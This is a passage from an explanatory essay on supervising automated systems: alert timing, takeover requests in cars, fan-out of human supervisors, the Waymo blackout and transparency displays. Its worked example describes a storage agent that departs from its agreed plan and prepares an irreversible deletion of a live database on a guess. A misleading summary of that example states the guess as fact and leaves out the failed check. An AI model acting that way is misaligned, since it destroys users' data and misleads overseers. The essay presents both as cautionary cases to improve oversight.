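Some pilots had improvised a signal of this kind. According to AIN's *icing and autopilot related incidents* (2009), Comair crews used to rest a leg against the trim wheel so they could feel the autopilot raising the nose to make up for lost speed. This worked only if a pilot's leg was touching the wheel. In one incident, the wheel would have turned 1.3 times as the nose rose seven degrees, but the aircraft still went out of control and damaged its tail.

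### Margins and how fast they shrink

A margin is the distance between the most a system can handle, A, and the present demand on it, D. If the margin is shrinking at a steady rate, the time left is

time left = (A − D) / rate at which the margin shrinks

Imagine two computer rooms, both at a comfortable 22°C.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity in use | 90%, unchanged for a week | 60%, rising by 1.5 points a minute |
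| Margin | 10 points | 40 points |
| Time left if the trend continues | no limit in sight | 27 minutes |
| An alert set at 85% | has sounded all week | will sound with 10 minutes left |

Technicians can learn nothing about either room from the thermometers. Judging by the margins alone, Room 1 seems to need help first, but Room 2 will overheat in half an hour. If technicians need 20 minutes to start a spare cooler, they need an alert while Room 2 is still at 70 percent. An alert based on time left would go off by then for Room 2 and would not go off for Room 1.

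The level still matters, because a sudden extra load of 10 points would use up Room 1's margin immediately. Rates are also harder to measure than levels. If each reading has a random error of 1 point, a rate calculated from two readings a minute apart has an error of about 1.4 points a minute, almost as large as the trend in Room 2. Taking the readings ten minutes apart reduces the error to 0.14 points a minute, but by then over a third of the 27 minutes has passed.

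A system may also measure the demand correctly but compare it with the wrong limit. With clean wings, the Comair aircraft would have stalled when its wings met the air at 18 degrees, and its stall warning was set to 10. But NTSB cites tunnel tests in which a wing section with thin, rough ice and a small ridge stalled at only 5 or 6 degrees, so a warning at 10 would come after the stall. Another manufacturer, ATR, already lowered its warning threshold from 12.5 to 7.5 degrees whenever pilots turned on the anti-icing system. FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT* explains that no regulation required the same of the Embraer, although the type had had six icing incidents with roll upsets since 1989.

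### Takeover requests in cars

A takeover request is a signal for a person to resume control within a given time. Cars that drive themselves on some roads depend on these requests. Norman has criticized rules that require a driver to sit ready for hours in case of trouble. In his view, automation is most dangerous when it works nearly all the time, because drivers come to expect it to work.

Drivers vary widely in how fast they respond. In a simulator experiment published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over on a motorway when nothing urgent was happening. Drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds after watching the road, with a median of 4.6 seconds. The median rose to 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that even after taking over, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

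Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car that asks the driver to take over must make its request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car may begin to slow to a stop by itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. The regulation therefore doesn't assume that every driver will be ready within ten seconds.

The regulation originally applied up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised this to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the usual maximum for the fallback, takes another 163 metres. A car would therefore have to recognize a problem more than half a kilometre ahead to request a takeover, wait ten seconds and still stop gently. It can do that for a motorway exit on its map but usually not for a tyre lying in the lane, so the regulation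 requires the car to handle an imminent collision itself.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car relied on its safety driver to take over in an emergency. NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier path, so it couldn't predict that she would cross. The software identified the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The audible alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the driver, who had been looking at a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

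The repeated changes of classification were a sign that the software was facing a situation beyond what it could handle. An alert based on them could have come several seconds earlier. Its usefulness would have depended on how often the software also reclassified harmless objects, which could have been every few minutes.

### Warning early or warning needlessly

The earlier a system warns, the more of its warnings will be unnecessary because the problem would have gone away without help. Suppose a car meets conditions it may not be able to handle, such as faded lane markings, and these conditions end at random after an average of ten seconds. The share that last at least L seconds is then e^(−L/10). If the car requests a takeover 5 seconds before it reaches its limit, about 39 percent of the requests will be unnecessary, but more than half of drivers who are reading may not be ready. If it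 requests a takeover 20 seconds ahead, nearly everyone will be ready, but about 86 percent of the requests will be unnecessary.

As with other alerts, a warning that asks less of the driver can be given with less certainty, so it is better to split the warning in two. An early notice only asks the driver to look up, so frequent false alarms are acceptable. The request to take the wheel can follow once the problem is more certain. The car can also slow down when its margin starts to shrink, which makes the driving task less demanding and gives the driver more time, even if the notice turns out to be unnecessary.

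### How well AI agents judge their own limits

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to a control wheel whose position reveals effort is the probability of success the agent states for a task. These probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the agent succeeds, for example if it completes 80 percent of the tasks to which it gives an 80 percent chance. But calibration alone doesn't show a supervisor which tasks to check, because an agent can be perfectly calibrated by giving every task a 90 percent chance and completing 90 percent of them.

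The models of early 2025 were often badly overconfident on hard questions. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Long Phan and colleagues asked models very difficult academic questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The models got most answers wrong, and their calibration errors exceeded 70 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem because it includes only questions that existing models had failed. Later models answer far more of them correctly.

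Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary scoring encourages models to guess, because a wrong answer loses no more points than a blank. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, then by the same reasoning as for the alert threshold, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. OpenAI, where most of these researchers worked, illustrated the difference between guessing and declining with two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model declined 1 percent of the questions and got 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong, with almost as many right answers. So models can learn to signal a limit, at least for single questions.

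Long tasks are harder to judge because small risks add up. An agent that is rightly 99 percent sure of each of 100 independent steps has only a 37 percent chance of getting them all right. If it reports its confidence only one step at a time, the supervisor will see 99 percent each time and never see the much lower figure for the whole task.

Agents can also signal a limit by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. People with around ten sessions' experience interrupted it in 5 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent), and more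 experienced users in around 9 percent.

The agent asked more often on hard tasks, as a sensible colleague would, and Anthropic takes this as a sign of "some calibration". But the data only count the alerts it raised, not how many of them were needed or how many it should have raised but didn't. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Claude also did the classifying, and almost all the sessions were programming.

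The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of stops. Another 21 percent were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13 percent to clarify a vague request, and 12 percent to get missing passwords or access. Concern that the task might be too difficult was not among the common reasons. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. In at least some of those cases, the agent had probably carried on when it should have asked.

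### Stopping after repeated failure

A fixed limit on failed attempts doesn't require an agent to judge itself. Suppose one task in ten is beyond an agent, and that it completes any other task on 60 percent of attempts. After n failures in a row, Bayes' rule gives

P(beyond the agent) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4ⁿ)

This is 22 percent after one failure, 41 percent after two and 63 percent after three. If the attempts are harmless, such as running a test on a copy of the code, three or four attempts may be reasonable. If each one changes a live system, one failure may be enough to call someone.

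The formula assumes the attempts are independent. An agent that keeps trying variations of the same idea may fail ten times at a task it could complete another way, so the failure count is weaker evidence about the task. Stopping still makes sense because the agent isn't making progress. The software that counts failures should run outside the agent, because an agent that wrongly believes an attempt succeeded won't count it as a failure.

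### Limits a system does not recognize

A system can sometimes warn that it is near a limit without having information about the cause. The autopilot on Comair 3272 had no information about ice, but a warning based on bank angle didn't need any. Software only had to compare the actual bank with the greatest bank the autopilot could command. Similarly, the second officer in the fuel leak didn't know why the gauge reading was odd, but mentioning it was enough to make the captain look.

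Norman accepted that any competent programmer could write a check for a known problem, such as an autopilot's growing correction. But in 1989 nobody knew how to build a system that would notice an unanticipated problem in different equipment and mention it as tactfully as a good colleague would. Today's language models can phrase the remark, but they can notice the problem only if it leaves some trace, such as rising effort, repeated failures or conflicting readings.

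The objection holds when the system shows no sign of difficulty. The agent that mistook the live customer database for a leftover copy would have worked quickly, met no errors and stated high confidence, so no measure of its effort would have looked unusual. Only evidence from outside its own reasoning, such as when the database last received data, could have exposed the mistake.

### Which cases reach people

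If agents handle the cases they can and call people for the rest, only the hardest cases may reach people. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, wants AI agents to respond first when software systems fail, and to call an engineer only for something "genuinely novel, with the evidence already assembled". Engineers would then get the difficult cases without the routine ones that used to keep them in practice.

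But an agent hands over the cases it recognizes as beyond it, and those aren't necessarily the hardest. If 100 of 1,000 incidents are beyond the agent, it might recognize 70 of them and call an engineer. It might also call about 5 percent of the other 900, perhaps because it lacks a password. Engineers would then receive 115 calls, 45 of them about problems the agent could have handled with a little help. The 30 it didn't recognize wouldn't reach an engineer until the agent had tried to fix them and failed.

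In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, worries most about cases like those 30. Hochstein expects agents to resolve many incidents, but predicts that one will eventually meet a problem it can't solve, and that its attempts to fix it will make things worse before anyone is called in. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did, possibly while the agent is still making changes. They would be in a similar position to the Comair pilots, who took over an aircraft that was already rolling onto its back. Hochstein offers no example of such an incident with an agent yet.

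An agent can make the handover easier if it stops making changes before it calls for help, lists what it has altered, and restores the earlier state where that is safe. Stopping can be harmful, as when the autopilot released the wheel. If the agent's last change is the only thing keeping a service running, it should keep that change in place until the engineer is ready to take over.

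## How many automated systems can one person supervise?

That depends on how long each system can run alone, how long each intervention takes, and how often several systems need help at once. In experiments, people have supervised anywhere from one vehicle to a dozen. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for the company's 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43. Each assistant can cover that many because the job is to answer questions the cars send, not to watch them drive. This arrangement can work well on an ordinary day but break down when many cars need help at once, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

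### Fan-out

Neglect time is how long a system keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long the supervisor then needs to get it going again. Fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise, follows from the two:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each delivery robot runs alone for 9 minutes and then needs one minute of help, fan-out is ten. Nine robots can run while the supervisor helps another, so the formula adds one for the robot being helped. If each robot runs alone for only 2 minutes, fan-out is three.

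Olsen and Goodrich derived the measure in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is a tenth for the first robot and a third for the second. They also warned against pursuing a long neglect time for its own sake. An engineer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, but the robot then gets less done. A robot that takes its instructions in formal logic might run alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take so long that the supervisor saves no time.

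The formula describes an ideal case in which the robots take turns. With ten robots, the supervisor is busy every minute and must reach each robot at the moment it stops. Real robots stop at irregular times. If running times and handling times vary randomly (exponentially, in the standard model) around the same averages of 9 minutes and one minute, the results are:

| Robots | Share of supervisor's time occupied | Average wait before help starts |
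|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 21 s |
| 7 | 64% | 58 s |
| 10 | 83% | 2 min |
| 15 | 98% | 5 min 18 s |

With ten robots, each one waits an average of two minutes for one minute of help, even though the supervisor is idle a sixth of the time. Whether that wait is acceptable depends on what the robot does in the meantime. A delivery robot parked on a pavement only loses two minutes, but a waiting car may be blocking a junction.

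### Experiments with robots and drones

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the formula in 2004 with simulated robots that searched mazes. Groups of eight people raced for prizes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to keep busy, and the researchers measured how many were moving on average.

| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
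| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The controls were identical, so the differences came from the robots and the mazes. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots also reduced fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, because the robots reached the next obstacle sooner. At that speed, people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

Olsen and Wood couldn't time people's thinking, so they calculated interaction time from the formula and checked whether it stayed the same for all three types of robot. It did in both sets of mazes above, which supports the formula, but on a smaller screen that people had to scroll, the simplest robots took more effort than the others. The researchers suspected that interaction time also grows with the number of robots, because a person has to choose which one to help and remember what it was doing. If so, a fan-out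 estimate based on one robot will be too high for ten.

The original formula leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added it:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the delivery robots wait an average of two minutes, fan-out drops from ten to four. A system may wait because the supervisor hasn't noticed it needs help or is busy with another system.

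To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Most of the waiting came from problems the operators hadn't noticed, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones in a queue. Including the waits reduced estimated capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest for a system that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators using that system still overlooked drones that needed a new route.

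One of the displays was a capacity warning. It highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested moving one of the deadlines. Operators with this display became preoccupied with fixing the schedule. In the harder sessions, their drones waited longer in queues, and the drones' problems went unnoticed for longer, than with the most automated system. Only three people used each display, so the result is tentative, but a warning about future workload can take attention away from present work.

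The new formula is also partly circular, because the waiting time it uses depends on the number of systems. Waits measured with four drones will be too short for eight. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of what a person can manage.

In several earlier studies, operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Ten of the delivery robots, taking turns, would occupy the supervisor completely, so a 70 percent limit allows seven. That is a reasonable figure for planning, but a manager can't use it to predict how long the queue will get if all seven robots stop at once.

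Supervising too few systems can also cause problems. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), an experiment at Coventry University, 24 people watched between three and nine simulated cars in a suburban setting. They only had to spot cars that might need help and pass them to someone else. They monitored best with five to seven cars and coped with brief surges to nine. With three, they tended to micromanage and called for interventions the cars didn't need.

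Previous estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from two to 12. The Coventry researchers attribute much of that disagreement to studies that mixed monitoring with intervening, because interventions vary widely in length. Their own estimate of five to seven applies to people who only monitor. A supervisor who also had to intervene would probably manage fewer.

### Sharing the work among several people

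A company with hundreds of vehicles can divide them among its supervisors or have all the supervisors share one queue of requests. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization MITRE, describes both arrangements. A supervisor with assigned vehicles can keep track of what each one is doing. With a shared queue, the next free supervisor takes the next request and has to work out the situation from the car's cameras and other sensors.

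Sharing shortens the waits considerably. Suppose 300 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. The work amounts to

300 × 30 s = 9,000 s per hour

which would fully occupy 2.5 people. Five people would be busy half the time. If each looks after 60 cars, a car will wait an average of 30 seconds for its supervisor to become free. If all five share one queue, the average wait is under 2 seconds, because someone is usually free. Even if people in the shared queue need 40 seconds per request to understand an unfamiliar scene, the average wait is only about 8 seconds.

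These figures assume that the cars need help independently. With 300 requests expected in an hour, independent cars will rarely make more than 350. But a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update can affect every car at once. If each of the 300 cars asks for help every four minutes, the same calculation gives 37.5 people. If this happens for one hour a day, the average over 24 hours is still only about four people, so a manager who plans by that average would think five were enough.

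The queue also grows very quickly. Five people who spend 30 seconds on each request can answer ten a minute, but 300 moving cars that each drive four minutes between requests make 75 a minute. Waiting cars don't make new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. By then, only about 40 cars are moving, 260 have stopped, and each answer takes about 26 minutes to arrive. Nearly 240 cars stop within the first ten minutes, which is probably less time than it would take to call in extra staff.

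### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) described the incident in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January.

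Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of the company's cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the normal volume, so the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park the cars or return them to their depots.

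During those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that California's rules count as needing outside help. Over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's staff or others retrieved the remaining cars manually, and the company knows of two that emergency workers moved. Waymo points out that not all the stops involved dark traffic lights, as some cars were stuck in traffic or behind another stationary vehicle. The company says nobody can be sure a car needed help without reviewing its stop.

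Waymo said in an earlier account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Dividing the 1,593 stops by that number wouldn't give a failure rate, because many of the stops had other causes. Waymo didn't report how many requests the cars made, how many assistants were on duty or how long the longest request waited, so nobody outside the company can work out how many more people it would have needed.

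Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes after the surge, and a queue can fill in far less time, which supports his criticism. Companies also have reason to suspend service early because cars returning to a depot after a suspension may still have to cross dark junctions and send more queries on the way.

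In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith offered a further, speculative explanation. He had seen companies in the industry handle requests badly when they received more than they had capacity for, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Some of the stopped cars in San Francisco were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may help a car that still can't move while the car blocking it waits further down the queue. Helping the front car first could free several at once.

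Waymo has added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so that managers can respond sooner. It has also added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they make.

The alert is easy to set up because the surge is much larger than normal variation. The 300 cars in the example normally make about 25 requests in five minutes. If software checks the count every five minutes and sounds an alert at 50, random variation alone will trigger it about once in 16 months, while the blackout would produce 50 requests within the first minute. Real demand also varies with traffic and time of day, so the threshold would have to vary too.

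An early alert is useful only if managers can then reduce the number of requests or answer them faster. In the example, doubling the staff to ten would still leave about 220 of the 300 cars stopped. If the regional marker eliminated nine requests in ten, the original five people could handle the rest and be busy about three quarters of the time. The marker is therefore likely to help more than extra staff. But it lets cars cross more junctions without a person's confirmation, so its safety depends on how well the cars judge those junctions alone. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

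In the filing, Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking should address. The company argued that its cars had recognized the dark lights in the vast majority of cases and that it had already identified improvements. That is a reasonable defence of the driving software but a less convincing one of the remote assistance, because a different emergency could produce a surge of requests that a blackout marker wouldn't prevent.

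### What companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how their remote assistance worked. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven refused to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo called the frequency of requests a trade secret. It also withheld its ratio of assistants to vehicles, although it gave totals of about 70 assistants and more than 3,000 cars.

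Markey's office treats the frequency of requests as a sign of how autonomous the vehicles are. In its reply to the senator, Waymo objected that the raw number means little, because a car may send a request even when it can confidently proceed, and usually resolves the situation before anyone answers. That is a fair point about autonomy, but to judge whether there are enough assistants, the public would need to know how many requests take up a person's time in the busiest hour, and Waymo withheld that number as well.

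Markey had asked for the average and the longest time between a vehicle's request and a person's response. The delays his office published are mostly the time a signal takes to travel one way:

| Company | One-way delay reported |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | 150 ms to US staff, 250 ms to staff in the Philippines |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it |
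| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | not disclosed |

Markey's office warns that an assistant who sees an outdated picture may give bad advice, which would matter most for a moving vehicle. But developers told Rudin and colleagues that their vehicles are stopped when they ask for and receive help. If so, a delay of a quarter of a second is minor compared with the minutes a car may spend in a queue. Waymo said only that the average time to an actual answer was "a matter of seconds". A monthly average can stay that low even if hundreds of cars wait a long time on one evening.

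The companies did describe some of their safeguards. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and, if necessary, activates more of them, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Tesla's assistants watch a queue of help requests. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that an Aurora truck that gets no answer should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. This protects the truck when staff are short, provided it has somewhere to pull off, but a hundred vehicles doing so in the same city may still obstruct traffic.

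Measuring remote assistants by answers per hour would count wrong answers as successes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### Supervising several AI agents

A programmer who runs several AI agents at once faces a similar limit. Suppose each agent works alone for 20 minutes, and the programmer then needs 10 minutes to read the result, correct it and assign the next task. The formula gives a fan-out of three agents. If a new model does the same work in 10 minutes, fan-out drops to two, as it did when Olsen and Wood sped up their robots.

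The programmer gets through six results an hour in both cases, because each takes 10 minutes to review. Adding agents or making them faster can't raise that number. To get through more, the programmer has to review each result more quickly or accept some without review. An agent that explains its changes clearly, or tests them beforehand, may save more time than one that works twice as fast.

The share of the programmer's day that goes into managing agents is

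share = number of agents × interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

Supervising two of the slower agents takes 67 percent of a person's day, and supervising three takes all of it. Calculating this share for real users requires more than the number of interruptions, which Anthropic counted in its study of Claude Code. It also requires knowing how long each interruption lasts and how long people spend reading finished work, which they may do without interrupting the agent.

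The timing of the work also matters. If the programmer starts eight 20-minute tasks at nine o'clock, all eight results arrive at 9:20, and the last one waits 70 minutes for its review. Starting the tasks ten minutes apart would avoid most of that wait. The programmer has less control over shared failures. If all eight agents use the same test server and it goes down, they may all stop and send questions within minutes. The programmer then needs to see that the questions have one cause, much as a refinery operator does in an alarm flood.

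Waiting does less harm in some jobs than in others. Finished code can sit in a queue overnight with little harm, although the programmer may be tempted to skim if the queue is long. An agent changing a live system is more like a drone or a car, because the situation may get worse while the agent waits.

Neglect time is also harder to measure for an agent than for a simple robot. Olsen and Wood first tried leaving their robots alone until they stopped, but this overestimated how long people would neglect them, because people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end. An agent that has misunderstood its task may not stop, so the time it runs before asking for help is a poor guide to how long it can safely be left alone. It is better to limit the time between checks by how much work the supervisor is willing to lose or how much damage the agent could do.

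### Which measures should trigger action

Rudin and colleagues advise companies to collect only the measures they use to make decisions. If the queue suddenly grows, they suggest adding assistants, taking vehicles off the road or handling the riskiest requests first. A supervisor or shift manager needs at least four measures, each with an action agreed in advance. The thresholds here are examples.

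| Measure | When to act | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate for each type of request | Twice the normal rate for that time of day | Look for a common cause, give all the affected systems one answer if that is safe, and send no more into the area |
| People available | Those on duty are busy more than 70% of the time | Call in more people, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of systems running |
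| Queue length | The people on duty can't clear it within the time a system can safely wait | Take the most dangerous requests first and start no new trips or tasks |
| Oldest waiting request | It passes the time limit for its type | Assign it to a named person, then move the system to a safe state or send someone to it |

The arrival rate gives the earliest warning, because it rises before the queue does. It needs to be broken down by type of question, since a fall in questions about parked lorries could hide a rise in questions about dark traffic lights.

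How long a car waits for help depends on both the length of the queue and the number of people available. If 20 cars are waiting and each request takes one person 30 seconds, the last car will wait about two minutes with five people available and about five minutes with two. The display should show the expected wait as well as the number of requests.

The age of the oldest request shows a long wait that an average would hide. If 99 cars get an answer in 5 seconds and one waits 20 minutes, perhaps while blocking an ambulance, the average is only 17 seconds.

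The drone experiment suggests that these measures should go mainly to a shift manager, so that the schedule doesn't distract the people answering requests. A programmer who supervises agents alone has no shift manager, so software could apply a simple rule, such as starting no new task while three results are waiting for review. In a larger operation, the manager needs the authority to suspend the service without asking permission, because the queue could fill in ten minutes while approval could take half an hour.

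## What should a supervisor be shown of a system's decisions?

A supervisor mainly needs to see what the system is about to do, what that will change, whether anyone can undo it, and what the system has assumed or failed to check. A complete record of the system's actions contains most of this, but people often fail to find it there. In experiments published in 2026, people checking AI agents' work missed between a third and three fifths of the errors, often while confident that the work was correct.

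### Mode confusion in cockpits

An autopilot's mode determines what it does, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set rate. The same setting can have different effects in different modes, so a pilot who is wrong about the mode will also be wrong about what the aircraft does next. Human-factors researchers call this mode confusion.

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. One likely explanation is that the crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute, but the autopilot was in the mode that controls the rate of descent. In that mode, an entry of 33 meant 3,300 feet a minute. The panel showed the number the crew had entered, but only a decimal point and a small mode label distinguished the two descents.

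In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods collected pilots' reports of being surprised by the flight computer of the Boeing 737-300. They then had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip that tested what they knew about it. The pilots handled routine tasks well but showed gaps in their knowledge of the computer's modes when an unusual situation left them little time. The cockpit displayed the active mode as a short code, but the automation could change modes without a command, for example on reaching a chosen altitude. A pilot who noticed the new code still had to remember what it implied for the rest of the flight.

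Earl Wiener surveyed crews of highly automated airliners in the 1980s and reported that they commonly asked what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. A mode code helps crews with only the first question.

Users of AI agents can make the same mistake. An instruction to clear out a folder is harmless if the agent is connected to a test copy, but may destroy data if it is connected to the live system. The screen should therefore always show the name of the connected system.

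### Three levels of transparency

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed situation awareness-based agent transparency, a model for displays that covers nearly the same three questions. Their "agents" were programs that planned or recommended actions for drones and ground robots, and were far simpler than today's AI agents.

| Level | What the display shows | Example for a search drone |
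|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and action | Drone 3 is flying to the harbour to look for a missing boat |
| 2 | The reasoning and constraints behind the action | It is dark, and this is the nearest drone with an infrared camera |
| 3 | Expected outcome and uncertainty | It should arrive at 21:40 with an 80 percent chance of having enough fuel to return, but the wind forecast is uncertain |

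At the third level, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, the display includes the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty about those predictions. The levels roughly match Endsley's three parts of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested displays at three levels of transparency. Participants gave orders to several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a program recommended a best plan and an alternative. Everyone completed eight missions with each display, and in three of the eight, outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions, made the program's best plan wrong. A participant who always accepted that plan would have been right 62.5 percent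 of the time.

Participants performed better as the display became more transparent. They also trusted the program more and found it more usable. Their workload and response times did not increase, whereas earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but increased workload and slowed responses.

The experiment's design favoured transparency, because the right decision depended on information from outside the program. Participants who could see the program's reasons could compare them with that information. A supervisor who has only the information the system has can compare its reasons with much less.

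Later results are more mixed. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies of displays based on the model, in which performance again improved without workload necessarily increasing. Trust rose with transparency, but adding information about uncertainty didn't raise it further. That may be a good result, since learning that a prediction is uncertain gives a supervisor no reason to trust it more.

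In another pair of army experiments, seeing a program's reasoning made people less complacent in the first, but adding information that made the situation ambiguous made them more complacent and worsened their performance. Seeing the reasoning had little effect in the second experiment, where people had more information about their surroundings. A separate army test of several displays found no significant differences in situation awareness or workload.

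A systematic review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues, published online in 2022, judged the overall effect on awareness and performance promising and found no general increase in workload. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, most of them on AI systems that give advice, and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference. Explanations therefore seem to help in some tasks, but a designer can't assume that a particular explanation will help.

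### From a long record to a decision summary

Suppose the storage agent from the first example has worked for 50 minutes and produced a log of 412 entries. The user had asked it to free two terabytes, and user and agent had agreed on a plan to delete expired log files and old backups. The agent carried out the plan but freed only 1.1 terabytes.

The agent then looked for other things to delete. At entry 371, it tried to find out when a database called orders-copy-2 had last received data, but did not have permission. At entry 409, it concluded that the database was unused because the name contained "copy" and nobody had opened it in the web console for 90 days. But the company had moved its online shop to that database in the spring.

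A decision summary reduces the record to what the supervisor needs for the next decision.

| Item | Decision summary | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Free 2 TB without affecting anything in use (1.1 TB freed so far) | The user's instructions and the storage meter |
| Next action | Delete the database orders-copy-2 (0.9 TB) | The command waiting to run |
| What it changes | Removes every record in the database. Programs that use it: not checked | The command and the log |
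| Can anyone undo it? | No, there is no backup | The backup system |
| Evidence relied on | "Copy" in the name, and no console visits for 90 days | The agent's reasoning |
| Uncertainty | The agent could not find out when the database last received data | The error at entry 371 |
| Departure from the plan | The plan covered log files and backups, not databases | A comparison with the agreed plan |

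A poor summary of the same record might read: "I have freed 1.1 TB by removing expired files. To reach the 2 TB target, I will now remove an unused database copy." This is short and almost entirely true, but it presents the guess that the database is unused as a fact, and it omits the missing backup, the failed check and the change of plan. A supervisor who reads it has no reason to look up entry 371.

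Software other than the agent can supply most of the information in the better summary. It can read the waiting command, look for a backup, find errors in the log and compare the action with the plan. Only the agent can supply its reasons, and the display should label them as the agent's.

A weakness of the summary is that its uncertainty row depends on the agent having tried to check the database. If the agent had never tried, the log would contain no error to show. Designers can address this by listing in advance the checks required before each kind of irreversible action. For deleting a database, the display would always include a line for when the database last received data, which would read "not checked" if nobody had looked.

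### What people miss when they check an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. The agent's ordinary display shows the planned steps, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. All participants worked for a large technology company and were somewhat familiar with agents.

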